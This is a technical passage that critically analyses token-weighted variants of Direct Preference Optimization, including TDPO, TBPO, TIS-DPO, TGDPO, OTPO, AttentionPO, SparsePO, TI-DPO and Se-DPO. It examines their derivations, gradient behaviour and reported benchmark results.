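$$\tilde m = \sum_{t \in y_w} w_t\, r_t - \sum_{t \in y_l} w_t\, r_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\tilde m)$$

Plain DPO has a weight of one everywhere. If no gradient flows through the weights themselves, the gradient coefficient of a token has the size

$$c_t = \beta\, w_t\, \sigma(-\tilde m)$$

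The weight here multiplies the token's own coefficient and also changes the margin, which sets the factor $\sigma(-\tilde m)$ for every token in the pair. At the start of training the margin is zero for any choice of weights, so the weight acts only through the coefficient. Later the two effects can work against each other.

Suppose the chosen response has four tokens with rewards of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the rewards in the rejected response add up to −1. The plain margin is 2, and every token has a coefficient of $0.119\beta$. If the first chosen token instead gets a weight of 2.5, the other three get 0.5, and the rejected tokens stay at 1, the margin rises to 3.1 and the shared factor falls to 0.043. The first token's coefficient is then $0.108\beta$, slightly less than before, and the other chosen tokens drop to $0.022\beta$. The main effect of emphasizing a token that the policy has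 already learned is therefore to shrink the coefficients of the other tokens in the pair. Extra weight on a chosen token with a negative reward would lower the margin and keep the pair's gradient large.

Doubling every weight is the same as doubling beta. A fair test of a weighting scheme therefore keeps the average weight at one, or tunes beta as carefully for plain DPO as for the weighted version.

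Weights also disturb the cancellation between the two responses. A shared opening drops out of the gradient only if each shared token has the same weight on both sides. At the first difference, where plain DPO changes only two logits, the direction of the update becomes

$$w_a(e_a - \pi_\theta) - w_b(e_b - \pi_\theta) = w_a e_a - w_b e_b - (w_a - w_b)\,\pi_\theta$$

If the chosen token has a weight of 3 and the rejected token a weight of 1, the update also lowers every token's logit at that position in proportion to twice that token's probability.

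### What weighting does to the derivation

In the token-level derivation of DPO, the intermediate values telescope and drop out. Weights break the telescope:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t r_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t R(s_t, y_t) - w_1 V(x) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} (w_{t-1} - w_t)\, V(s_t)$$

The last sum is zero when the weights are equal. Otherwise, a value term remains wherever the weight changes from one token to the next. Where the responses share an opening, these terms cancel between them if the weights match. Once the responses diverge, their states differ, and so do the terms. Computing the terms would require averaging over every possible continuation. Most weighted losses omit them and are therefore approximations.

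In the two-token example, the judge prefers AA to BB 80% of the time, and the optimal policy's token rewards are 0.405 and 0.288 for AA and −0.693 and 0 for BB. With a weight of 1.5 on the first position and 0.5 on the second, the weighted margin is 1.792, which implies a preference of 86%. Reversing the weights gives 73%. Neither matches the judge's 80%, so training on the weighted loss moves the policy away from the optimal one, even with unlimited data.

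Increasing a token's weight makes its updates larger early in training but its total change smaller if training converges. If the data compare all four responses and the first position has a weight of 1.5, the loss is lowest for a policy that picks A first with probability 0.68 instead of 0.75, then picks a second A with probability 0.80 instead of 0.67. The first position moves less from the reference model because, with a larger weight, a smaller log-ratio is enough to produce its part of the margin.

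### A loose bound and a dropped offset

Two papers try to justify the approximation. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, start from an RLHF objective in which the KL penalty counts each token by its weight. They then follow DPO's original proof as if the weighted sum of log-probabilities were the log-probability of a response. The proof no longer goes through exactly, because the policy still samples responses from its unweighted probabilities, and the objective is therefore not a KL divergence with a simple minimum. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and bound the resulting error:

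$$D_{\text{TV}} \le \sqrt{\frac{\delta C}{2}} \left( \sqrt{L_{\text{DPO}} + L_{\text{opt}}} + \sqrt{L_{\text{DPO}} + \tilde L} \right)$$

The *total variation distance* on the left compares the derived policy with the true optimum of the weighted objective. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that never produce the same response. On the right, $\delta$ is the largest difference between any weight and 1, $C$ is the largest absolute log-ratio of any token, and the three $L$ terms are the average response lengths under plain DPO's optimum, the true weighted optimum and the derived policy.

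The error goes to zero as the weights approach one, but for weights of the size the paper uses, the bound is almost uninformative. In one of its datasets, chosen responses average 269 tokens, and the heaviest token has on average 12.4% of its response's total weight, about 33 times an equal share. So $\delta$ is at least 32. If all the lengths are 269, the bound drops below 1 only when $C$ is less than about 0.00003, which means that no token's probability changes by more than 0.003%, far less than in any useful training.

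Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, use an upper bound instead. They split the objective into a separate problem for each position. The best total is at most the sum of the best values at each position, because each problem may use a different policy. To make these problems solvable, they treat the text before each position as fixed data that doesn't depend on the policy. Then they multiply beta at each token by a weight. The solution at each position has its own normalizing term $Z(s_t)$, and these terms add up to an offset $d$ between the responses, so the preference probability is $\sigma(\tilde m + d)$.

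Zhu and colleagues drop the offset $d$. They argue that because $d$ does not depend on the policy and the sigmoid is increasing, whatever raises $\sigma(\tilde m)$ also raises $\sigma(\tilde m + d)$. This is true for a single pair, but training minimizes a loss summed over many pairs that share parameters, and there the offset matters. For example, if two pairs share a single parameter $z$ and have margins $z$ and $-z$, their summed loss is lowest at $z = 0$. Adding an offset of 2 to the first pair's margin moves the minimum to $z = -1$.

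SimPO's target margin is an offset of this kind. Zhu and colleagues use the same argument to derive SimPO from their own loss, yet they tune SimPO's target margin to values from 0.5 to 3.0 across settings. This tuning would be pointless if offsets had no effect. Their upper bound also gives no estimate of how far the resulting policy is from the optimum. The case for weighted losses therefore has to rest on experiments.

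### TDPO keeps equal weights and adds KL terms

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced TDPO, which often appears in lists of token-weighting methods although it doesn't weight tokens. It keeps the plain margin and adds a correction for how far the policy has moved at each position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(m + \beta K_w - \beta K_l\big), \qquad K = \sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

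Here $K_w$ sums over the positions of the chosen response and $K_l$ over those of the rejected one. TDPO turns the position-specific normalizing terms, which other methods discard, into KL divergences that can be computed during training. The correction also cancels the negative average of the token rewards under the reference model. In the earlier example, a policy that moved two tokens from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2 had log-ratios of 0.47 and −0.92. The KL divergence at that position is 0.22, and adding it to each log-ratio gives 0.69 and −0.69, which average zero under the reference model.

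The KL terms do change the gradient, even with equal weights. The slope of $K$ with respect to the logits is $\pi_\theta - \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Adding this to the usual $e_y - \pi_\theta$ gives

$$e_y - \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

With TDPO's full KL terms, the reference model's probabilities replace the policy's in the logit gradients. Apart from the pair's shared factor, the gradients of chosen and rejected tokens therefore keep their initial size instead of growing apart as in plain DPO. TDPO changes which tokens receive gradient based on the reference model's confidence, not on any estimate of what the judge cared about.

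Reruns of TDPO have produced different results, perhaps partly because they scaled the KL terms differently. Zhu and colleagues multiplied the terms by 0.01, which makes the loss almost identical to DPO's, and the results were almost identical too. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 40.7 for TDPO and 41.7 for DPO. Huang and colleagues used a scale of 0.5 and a learning rate five times that of their own method. Their plain win rates were 37.34 for TDPO and 44.72 for DPO, and they found more hallucination in TDPO's answers to maths and coding questions. They retrained TDPO but took DPO from a public checkpoint with tuned settings, so the comparison favours DPO.

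### TBPO assumes a preference at every position

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, change the preference model itself. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), assumes a Bradley-Terry comparison at each position $t$, between the next token of the chosen response and the next token of the rejected one, each in its own context. In terms of the policy, the margin of that comparison is

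$$m_t = r_t^w - r_t^l + B(s_t^w) - B(s_t^l)$$

The baseline $B$ depends only on the text so far and corrects for the possibility that one response is already ahead. One version, TBPO-Q, learns the baseline with a small network on top of the model's last layer. The other, TBPO-A, estimates it from the KL divergence between the reference model and the policy. For responses of equal length, TBPO-A's margins therefore add up to TDPO's margin, but TDPO applies one loss to the total, while TBPO applies a loss at each position and averages the losses.

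This removes the uniform coefficient. With the settings of the main experiments, and $T$ for the number of tokens in the shorter response, the loss at one position works out to $(e^{-m_t} - m_t - 1)/4$, up to the averaging, and the coefficient on each of the two tokens is

$$c_t = \frac{\beta}{4T}\left(1 + e^{-m_t}\right)$$

This coefficient starts at $\beta/2T$ and rises steeply at positions where the policy favors the rejected side. It levels off at $\beta/4T$ at positions the policy already ranks correctly, whereas DPO's coefficient fades to zero at every position in the pair together.

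The assumption behind this is hard to accept literally, because after two independent answers diverge, their tokens at position $t$ are not alternatives to each other. If one answer begins "Mary Shelley published Frankenstein" and the other "Frankenstein is by Mary Shelley", and each word is a token, the fourth comparison is between "Frankenstein" and "Mary". No judge compared those words, and it's unclear what a preference between them would mean. The loss also ignores tokens past the end of the shorter response. If the chosen response has 250 tokens and the rejected one has 400, the last 150 tokens of the rejected response contribute nothing, even if they contain the error.

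TBPO's win probabilities also fail to add up to one. Nguyen and colleagues define the probability that one response beats another as the product of its probabilities of winning at each step. For two equally good responses of two tokens, this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in each direction, for a total of 0.5. Rescaling can make the total one, but the odds of the whole comparison are then the product of the odds at each step, so the log odds are the sum of the step margins. The rescaled model is a single Bradley-Terry comparison of whole responses, the model TBPO was meant to replace.

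Nguyen and colleagues reply that they don't treat the label as a definitive judgment of every token. They describe the method as a surrogate that encourages progressively better partial responses, with a baseline to prevent the whole difference from being attributed to a single token. But the loss does use the same winner at every position of a pair. Suppose the data contain many comparisons of AA with BB, and AA wins 80% of them. The loss is then lowest when the margin at each position is 1.386, which is the entire difference between the responses. Without a baseline, both positions learn the full preference. A learned baseline could assign the 1.386 at the second position to the first A, where most of the difference arose.

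So the assumption is best read as a claim that a response that ends up preferred was probably also better when it was only partly written. That is plausible for a maths problem in which an early mistake decides the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, three-fourths of the students in a grade have a desktop computer and 20 do not. The baseline model starts by subtracting 20 from 75, and nothing it writes afterwards can fix the mistake. The claim is much less plausible for a good essay with one false date near the end.

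The main comparison averages scores on six benchmarks of general ability, including GSM8K. Training times are relative to DPO on the same four H100 chips.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 | 1.00 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 | 1.33 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 | 3.04 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 | 1.54 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 | 1.41 |
| TBPO without the baseline correction | | 68.37 | |

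In the ablation in the last row, switching off the correction removes about half of TBPO's gain over DPO on Llama. The other half remains despite the objections to copying the label. It could come from the step-by-step comparison, the different shape of the loss, or averaging over positions. A run with DPO's logistic loss at each position would help to separate these explanations. When the researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the pairs, TBPO's averages fell to about 67.5, still above DPO's average with clean labels.

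### TIS-DPO contrasts two models

The remaining methods keep the comparison between whole responses and look for good token weights. TIS-DPO, from a 2025 paper by Liu, Bai and colleagues, uses the idea of *importance sampling*, which weights each item in a dataset by its probability under an ideal distribution divided by its probability under the actual one. An item that appears half as often as it would in the ideal dataset, for example, is counted twice. In TIS-DPO's ideal dataset, every token in a chosen response deserves to be there, and the same is true of rejected responses.

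Nobody has that dataset, so TIS-DPO estimates the weights from two contrasting models, one inclined towards good responses ($\pi^+$) and one towards bad responses ($\pi^-$). The weight depends on the gap between them:

$$\log \frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^-(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

A large gap marks a token as typical of good responses, so the token gets a larger weight in a chosen response and a smaller one in a rejected response. Nguyen and colleagues list three ways to obtain the two models: prompt one model in two contrasting ways, train separate models on the winning and losing responses, or run DPO once with the original labels and once with them reversed.

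With the last option, the reference model cancels and the gap is the difference between two DPO token rewards, divided by beta. This improves on a single DPO model by removing any drift that the two runs share, such as a general change in how likely line breaks are, while keeping effects that depend on the labels. But if the pairs contain a misleading pattern, such as strong models using more line breaks, reversing the labels also reverses that pattern, so it stays in the weights.

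Importance sampling gives an unbiased objective when the weights are exact, but estimated weights carry over the errors of the models that produced them. The auxiliary models also account for most of the threefold training time in the table. TIS-DPO beats DPO there by 0.36 points on Mistral and 0.58 on Llama. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response would show how much of such a gain depends on which tokens get which weights.

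### TGDPO reuses a finished DPO model

Zhu and colleagues take their weights from a single DPO model that has already finished training. If $\hat r_t$ is that model's token reward, the weights are

$$w_t = 1 + \alpha\, \hat r_t \ \text{ (chosen)}, \qquad w_t = 1 - \alpha\, \hat r_t \ \text{ (rejected)}$$

The update raises a chosen token more strongly if the first model rewards it, and lowers a rejected token more strongly if the first model penalizes it. A penalized token in a chosen response has a weight that is below one but positive, so its own gradient still raises its probability, only less strongly. Zhu and colleagues write instead that such a token will progressively lose probability.

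The method needs a complete DPO run before the main one, so it roughly doubles the training. The comparison with DPO is fairly clean in several settings, because the researchers trained both DPO and TGDPO with a beta of 0.1. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, along with the weight that the formula assigns to a chosen token whose probability the first DPO model has doubled.

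| Policy | Weight of a token twice as likely | DPO | TGDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.003 | 34.8 / 26.7 | 43.9 / 34.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.139 | 29.6 / 23.2 | 35.8 / 25.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.035 | 40.8 / 26.4 | 43.0 / 30.7 |

TGDPO does better in every comparison, but the 8B model gains the most even though its weights are closest to one. The researchers computed its token rewards with a beta of 0.01 and set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so even a token that had become 1,000 times more likely would have a weight of only 1.035. A loss with such weights is nearly plain DPO and should produce nearly the same model. Either the training code used larger rewards than the formula implies, or something other than the weights differed between the runs.

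A better-tuned baseline also closes much of the gap. With a beta of 0.01, DPO reached 41.7 and 30.4 on the 8B model.

Zhu and colleagues report that TGDPO is robust to the quality of its token rewards. When they took the rewards from the weaker DPO model (beta of 0.1), the scores were 42.8 and 34.3. This could mean that the method is robust to poor credit assignment, but it could also mean that the weights have little effect.

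In a further experiment that started from a fine-tuned model without preference training, the source of the token rewards seemed to matter a great deal. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 12.8 with DPO's rewards and 26.9 with SimPO's. The runs also used different values of $\beta$ and $\alpha$, so the source of the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

### OTPO matches the two responses

*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting Scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced OTPO, which derives weights from the pair itself. *Optimal transport* is the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. Here the places are the tokens of the two responses, and the cost of matching token $i$ with token $j$ is the Euclidean distance between their hidden states. If $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the amount moved between them, the plan minimizes

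$$\sum_{i \in y_w} \sum_{j \in y_l} \Gamma_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert$$

and a token's weight is the total amount that it sends or receives, $\sum_j \Gamma_{ij}$ for a chosen token. In the basic version of the problem these totals are fixed in advance, and the weights would come out exactly as they went in. The totals can carry information only if the plan may leave tokens partly unmatched, at a penalty. Tokens with a close counterpart in the other response then keep a high weight, and tokens with nothing similar on the other side lose weight.

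This suits the *Frankenstein* pair rather well. "1818" and "1828" should have similar hidden states, so they would match and count fully, while "title page" would have no match and count for less. But similarity doesn't indicate error. Two correct mentions of "Mary Shelley" would match at least as well as the two dates, and a false claim with no parallel in the better answer would get less weight when it should get more.

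OTPO needs no additional model. Huang and colleagues trained it with the settings that its authors recommend for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the results against DPO were mixed:

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, plain | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base: DPO | 22.88 | 17.70 | 38.54 | 6.54 |
| OTPO | 24.24 | 14.43 | 46.31 | 6.22 |
| AttentionPO | 21.55 | 20.23 | 49.72 | 6.52 |
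| Llama-3-8B, instruct: DPO | 49.02 | 44.72 | 53.98 | 6.73 |
| OTPO | 51.26 | 44.65 | 52.60 | 6.91 |
| AttentionPO | 60.77 | 58.29 | 52.06 | 7.19 |

The "base" model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. These figures compare complete methods, so crediting the gains to the transport plan would require a comparison with a version of OTPO that has the same settings but uses a random matching.

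### AttentionPO uses the reference model as a judge

AttentionPO, Huang and colleagues' own method, takes its weights from the *attention* of the frozen reference model, the network from which the policy starts. Attention is the set of numbers that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the state at a given position.

The researchers show it both responses without the label and prompt it to answer "A" or "B" for the better one. They then record how strongly the position of this one-token verdict attends to each response token in the last layer, averaged over the attention heads. They repeat this with the responses in the opposite order and average again. If $a_t$ is a token's share of the attention within its own response, the weight is

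$$w_t = |y|\, a_t$$

so the weights average one. The first token needs special treatment, because models tend to park attention there regardless of its content. It took 12.55% of the total in the base model, and the researchers reset it to an equal share. The whole procedure costs two additional forward passes for each pair.

To show that the weights are sensible, Huang and colleagues list the tokens with the highest average share. In the base model, most are judgment words such as "True", "False", "No" and "Neutral". This is partly an effect of response length. The shares add up to one within each response, so the tokens in a three-token answer average a third each, whatever the judge attends to, and very short answers are typically one-word labels. Ranking tokens by $|y|\,a_t$ would remove this effect.

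With the base model, AttentionPO scored about 11 points higher than DPO on Arena-Hard but slightly lower on length-controlled win rate. With the instruct model, it scored about 12 points higher on length-controlled win rate but slightly lower on Arena-Hard. The researchers tuned beta for AttentionPO but used existing checkpoints for DPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

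The ablations better isolate the effect of the weights, since they change the weights and keep the rest of the training mostly the same. The instruct model's length-controlled score was 60.77 with attention from the last layer and 54.84 with attention combined across all layers. Putting the excess weight back on the first token made little difference, at 61.14. In another ablation, the model gave each phrase a written importance rating from 1 to 5. This produced a length-controlled score of 57.95 and the best Arena-Hard score, 61.41 against 52.06. However, only about 10,000 pairs had usable ratings, and the model trained on them for up to five epochs instead of one.

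The most telling test exchanged the weights between models. When the instruct model trained with the base model's attention, its length-controlled score fell from 60.77 to 48.54, about the same as DPO's, and its Arena-Hard score fell to 45.71, well below DPO's. When the base model trained with the instruct model's attention, its scores improved from 21.55 to 26.97 and from 49.72 to 58.21. The loss and the training pairs stayed the same in each case, so the placement of the weights matters. However, no run set every weight to one and kept beta the same, so the exchange shows that some weights are better than others, but not how much the good ones improve on no weighting.

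## Weights computed from the policy's own signals

DPO already computes a probability and a hidden state for every token, in both the policy and the reference model. Several methods derive token weights from these quantities, which avoids the cost of another model or a separate DPO run. But the weights may then depend on the policy they are helping to train. In that case, the gradient of a weighted token reward has two terms:

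$$\nabla_\theta (w_t r_t) = w_t \nabla_\theta r_t + r_t \nabla_\theta w_t$$

The term with $\nabla_\theta r_t$ changes the token's probability, and the term with $\nabla_\theta w_t$ changes its weight. Training code can *detach* the weights, treating them as constants in the gradient, so that only the first term remains. Otherwise, training can also lower the loss by shifting weight between tokens.

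### Learned masks in SparsePO

Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, multiply each token reward by a mask value $u_t$ and each position's KL divergence $K_t$ by a mask value $d_t$:

$$\tilde m = \sum_{t \in y_w} \left(u_t\, r_t - \beta\, d_t K_t\right) - \sum_{t \in y_l} \left(u_t\, r_t - \beta\, d_t K_t\right)$$

The two masks can be separate or identical. The KL term comes from TDPO, but SparsePO averages over the policy's probabilities instead of the reference model's, and subtracts the term instead of adding it.

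A small network computes the masks from the reference model's hidden states. Its final ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so it can drop a token completely. The reference model is frozen, so no gradient reaches the policy through the masks, but the loss that trains the policy also trains the mask network. Ignoring the KL terms, this loss decreases when the mask gives more weight to tokens whose rewards agree with the label and less to tokens whose rewards contradict it. An unconstrained mask could therefore lower the loss by zeroing every token whose reward contradicts the label.

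SparsePO limits this freedom by using the same mask network for both responses. When the researchers tried separate networks for chosen and rejected responses, the masks overfitted. The ReLU sets no upper limit on mask values, although the derivation assumes they lie between zero and one. Unless the code adds a limit, training can lower the loss by increasing the reward mask at every token, which has the same effect on the margin's reward terms as a larger beta.

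One experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the judge. At the start, about 80% of the values in the reward mask were zero. This share rose slightly, then fell for the rest of training, reaching 20% in the least sparse mask. That mask therefore used four-fifths of the tokens, although a few words might be expected to decide a preference based on sentiment. The weights on those tokens could still have been very unequal, since the share of zeros does not measure the sizes of the other values.

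Christopoulou and colleagues found that the best level of sparsity was 60–80% for helpfulness and 20–40% for summaries and code. They suggest that a toxic word can spoil a whole response, while a program's correctness depends on most of its tokens. But they varied sparsity by changing beta, which also changes how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference model. A cleaner test would set the share of dropped tokens directly while holding beta constant.

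The gains in performance were small and uneven. The researchers trained Pythia 1.4B on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, then measured its reasoning and instruction-following. The average score was 7.22 before preference training, 5.74 after DPO, 6.65 with a shared mask and 6.25 with separate masks, so the masks prevented only part of the decline. A simpler variant with no learned parameters, which takes its mask directly from the reference model's activations, scored 6.45, so learning the mask added little at best.

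On the coding test MBPP, the model trained with the shared mask solved 64.8% of problems at least once in 100 attempts, compared with 62.4% for DPO. On HumanEval, another coding test, it solved 42.68% by the same measure, compared with 46.34% for DPO.

### Gradient attribution in TI-DPO

*Gradient attribution* estimates how much each part of a network's input affects its output. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, use it to weight tokens. Their method, TI-DPO, takes the largest logit at the response's last prediction and computes its gradient with respect to each earlier token's *input embedding* $e_t$, the vector that represents the token when it enters the network. The importance score is the sum of the absolute values in that gradient:

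$$I_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \max_v z_v^{\text{last}}}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert_1$$

The method then divides the scores by their sum and mixes them with a bell curve, called the Gaussian prior:

$$w_t = \lambda \frac{I_t}{\sum_s I_s} + (1-\lambda)\, P_t, \qquad P_t = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t-\mu}{T/4}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the middle of the response and $\lambda$ sets the mixture. The curve gives a token in the middle about seven times the value of one at either end.

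The importance score does not depend on the preference label. In the *Frankenstein* example, the rejected response ends with a full stop, so a word scores highly if it affects the model's confidence in its final prediction, which is usually that full stop. The false date might not affect that confidence. A score based on the gradient of the margin would fit the name "token importance" better.

The bell curve is meant to correct for models' tendency to attend more to the beginning and end of a text than to its middle. But a model's attention to a position doesn't establish how much that position matters to the judge. In the truncation experiments in *Shallow Preference Signals*, training on the first half of each response worked about as well as training on all of it, which is evidence against weighting the middle most heavily.

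The formula also leaves the scale unclear. The attribution scores add up to one, but the bell curve as printed adds up to about 120 over a response of 200 tokens. With $\lambda = 0.5$, attribution would supply less than 1% of the total weight. If the code normalizes the curve, the two terms contribute equally, but the weights add up to one instead of 200, which acts like dividing beta by the response's length.

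TI-DPO also adds a *triplet loss*. The policy generates a third response, and the loss penalizes it unless its token log-ratios are closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected response's by a set margin. The distance compares log-ratios at matching positions, regardless of which tokens appear there. At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, so all the distances are zero and the triplet loss has no gradient.

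Yang and colleagues tested the components on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reported scores in six categories, including maths, code and reliability. The averages are:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 54.0 |
| Random weights, with triplet loss | 55.2 |
| Uniform weights, with triplet loss | 56.6 |
| Full weights, no triplet loss | 58.3 |
| Attribution without the bell curve, with triplet loss | 58.5 |
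| Full TI-DPO | 60.7 |

Removing the triplet loss lowers performance by 2.4 points, and making the weights uniform lowers it by about 4. Attribution alone gains 1.9 points over uniform weights, and adding the bell curve gains another 2.2. The bell curve, which ignores the text, therefore contributes at least as much as the attribution scores. Testing the bell curve alone would show whether attribution is needed. The comparison with uniform weights may also reflect a change in scale, because giving every token an unadjusted weight of one gives a long response a much larger total weight.

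Across three models and six benchmarks, TI-DPO averaged 62.3, compared with 57.7 for DPO, 61.1 for TIS-DPO and 62.1 for GRPO. It is unclear from the published algorithm whether the weights are detached. The code probably treats them as constants, because the weights are gradients and passing gradient through them would require second derivatives.

### The signal-to-noise rule in Se-DPO

*Se-DPO* computes weights from the size of each token reward, and recomputes them throughout training because those rewards keep changing. Its weighting rule comes from a statistical argument. Suppose each measured reward is a true reward $r_t^*$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. If the noise is independent between tokens, the variance of the weighted sum is

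$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum_t w_t r_t\right) = \sum_t w_t^2 \sigma_t^2$$

Setting every weight to zero would make this variance zero but also remove the signal. The derivation therefore fixes the total signal $\sum_t w_t |r_t^*|$ at a constant and minimizes the variance subject to that constraint. With a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$, the condition for each token is $2 w_t \sigma_t^2 = \mu |r_t^*|$, so

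$$w_t \propto \frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Suppose four tokens have reward sizes of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 and noise variances of 2, 1, 1 and 0.5. The ratios of reward size to noise variance are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.2. Dividing by that mean gives weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The last token's reward is half as large as the first's, but it gets twice the weight because it has a quarter of the noise variance.

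Uniform weights would give a total signal of 0.8 and a variance of 4.5. The new weights raise the signal to 0.9 with the same variance. If we scale them down to bring the signal back to 0.8, the variance falls to about 3.6.

The rule requires the true rewards, but Se-DPO uses the measured ones. In this example, that substitution would remove most of the rule's benefit. If a token had a true reward of 0.1 and normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, its measured reward would have an average absolute value of about 0.8, nearly all of it noise. Dividing by the variance reduces the weight of noisy tokens but doesn't identify which of them carry signal.

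The constraint also uses the absolute value of each reward. In a chosen response, rewards of 0.4 and −0.4 cancel in the margin but count as 0.8 of signal in the derivation. Se-DPO therefore gives extra weight to tokens that the policy has strongly favored or penalized, in both chosen and rejected responses.

*Se-DPO* interprets its weights as a separate beta for each token. It defines the weight as $\beta/\beta_t$ and says that a large weight lets a token move further from the reference model, but its equations imply the reciprocal weight, $\beta_t/\beta$. At the optimum, the reward at a position is $\beta_t$ times the log-ratio, apart from the normalizing term. That product equals the token reward times $\beta_t/\beta$. A large weight in the loss therefore corresponds to a token staying closer to the reference model once training converges, as in the earlier two-token example with unequal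 weights.

### The calibration network and gradients through the weights

Se-DPO uses the reference model's entropy as a stand-in for the noise variance. It passes each token's reward size and entropy to a small *calibration network*, which outputs a positive number, and then divides these numbers by their mean within the response so that the average weight is one. Dividing the reward size directly by the entropy would be unstable. A token with a reward of 0.01 and an entropy of 0.001 would get 40 times the weight of one with a reward of 0.5 and an entropy of 2.

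The network has one hidden layer of 16 units and 65 parameters in total. It is trained jointly with the policy on the DPO loss. That loss doesn't train it to estimate noise, so the derivation guides the choice of inputs but doesn't determine the weights. The network can lower the loss by emphasizing whichever combinations of reward size and entropy tend to agree with the labels.

All token rewards are close to zero early in training, so Se-DPO keeps every weight at one during a *warmup* before it activates the network. The warmup lasts for about 4% of the training steps in the main experiments.

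The published algorithm updates the policy and the network from the same loss and includes no step to detach the weights. If the code follows it, gradient reaches the policy through the reward sizes. We can show that this effect can be large with the four-token example, using the simple ratio, treating all four rewards as positive and placing the tokens in a chosen response. The coefficients below leave out the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\tilde m)$.

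| Reward | Noise variance | Coefficient with detached weights | Coefficient with gradient through the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.13 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 |

Two coefficients become negative, so training would lower the probability of the corresponding tokens in the chosen response. Reducing their small rewards shifts weight to the tokens with larger rewards, which widens the weighted margin. The calibration network may behave differently from the simple ratio, but normalization creates the same incentive.

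### Se-DPO's results and ablations

For the main experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. The answer that ArmoRM, a reward model, scored highest became the chosen response, and the one it scored lowest became the rejected response.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, plain | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8 | 38.2 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
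| Frozen weights | 41.2 | | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 42.5 | 40.1 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 47.4 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

Se-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about 21% longer than DPO's, but the gain of 9.2 points after length control suggests that length doesn't explain most of the improvement.

The drop of 1.3 points on MT-Bench is large for a ten-point scale. When a different reward model, PairRM, labelled the pairs, the score also fell, from 8.0 to 7.4. In that run, Se-DPO scored above 9 on writing, role-play, science and humanities questions, but only 4.5 on reasoning, 4.6 on coding and 3.9 on maths. There is no matching breakdown for DPO, so these last three categories may not account for the whole decline. If they did, and DPO equalled Se-DPO in the other five, DPO would have averaged about 5.9 on these three. The score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose instead, from 7.9 to 8.3.

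The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores that Se-DPO reports for DPO and TGDPO match those in TGDPO's paper to the decimal in every setting except Llama-3-8B with ArmoRM. Se-DPO probably reused those three settings' results instead of retraining the baselines, so its own models may have been trained or judged differently.

The run with frozen weights is the main evidence that weights should change during training. It computes the weights once, at the end of the warmup, and keeps them fixed. But the learning rate is still rising at that point. If it rises linearly and later decays to zero, the steps so far would account for less than 2% of the run's summed learning rate, so the policy's token rewards would be tiny and the calibration network untrained. Poor results with these weights therefore do not show that frozen weights from a later checkpoint would fail.

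Each training run also lasts only one epoch, so the policy sees each pair once and Se-DPO never revises that pair's weights. Later pairs receive weights from a more fully trained model. A fairer control would take weights from the end of a Se-DPO run, keep them fixed and use them to train a new policy.

The effect of the warmup is hard to interpret. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the scores were:

| Warmup | AlpacaEval 2, plain | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
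|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.57 | 33.03 | 22.1 |
| 4% | 34.20 | 32.60 | 28.8 |
| 20% | 31.15 | 31.50 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 32.08 | 32.53 | 25.2 |

DPO scored 29.6 on the plain AlpacaEval 2 measure and 23.2 on Arena-Hard, so Se-DPO was below DPO on Arena-Hard with no warmup and with a 20% warmup. The score rose again with a 50% warmup, which doesn't fit the explanation that a short warmup stabilizes training and a long one wastes time. Random variation or tuning to the benchmark could account for some of the advantage with a 4% warmup.

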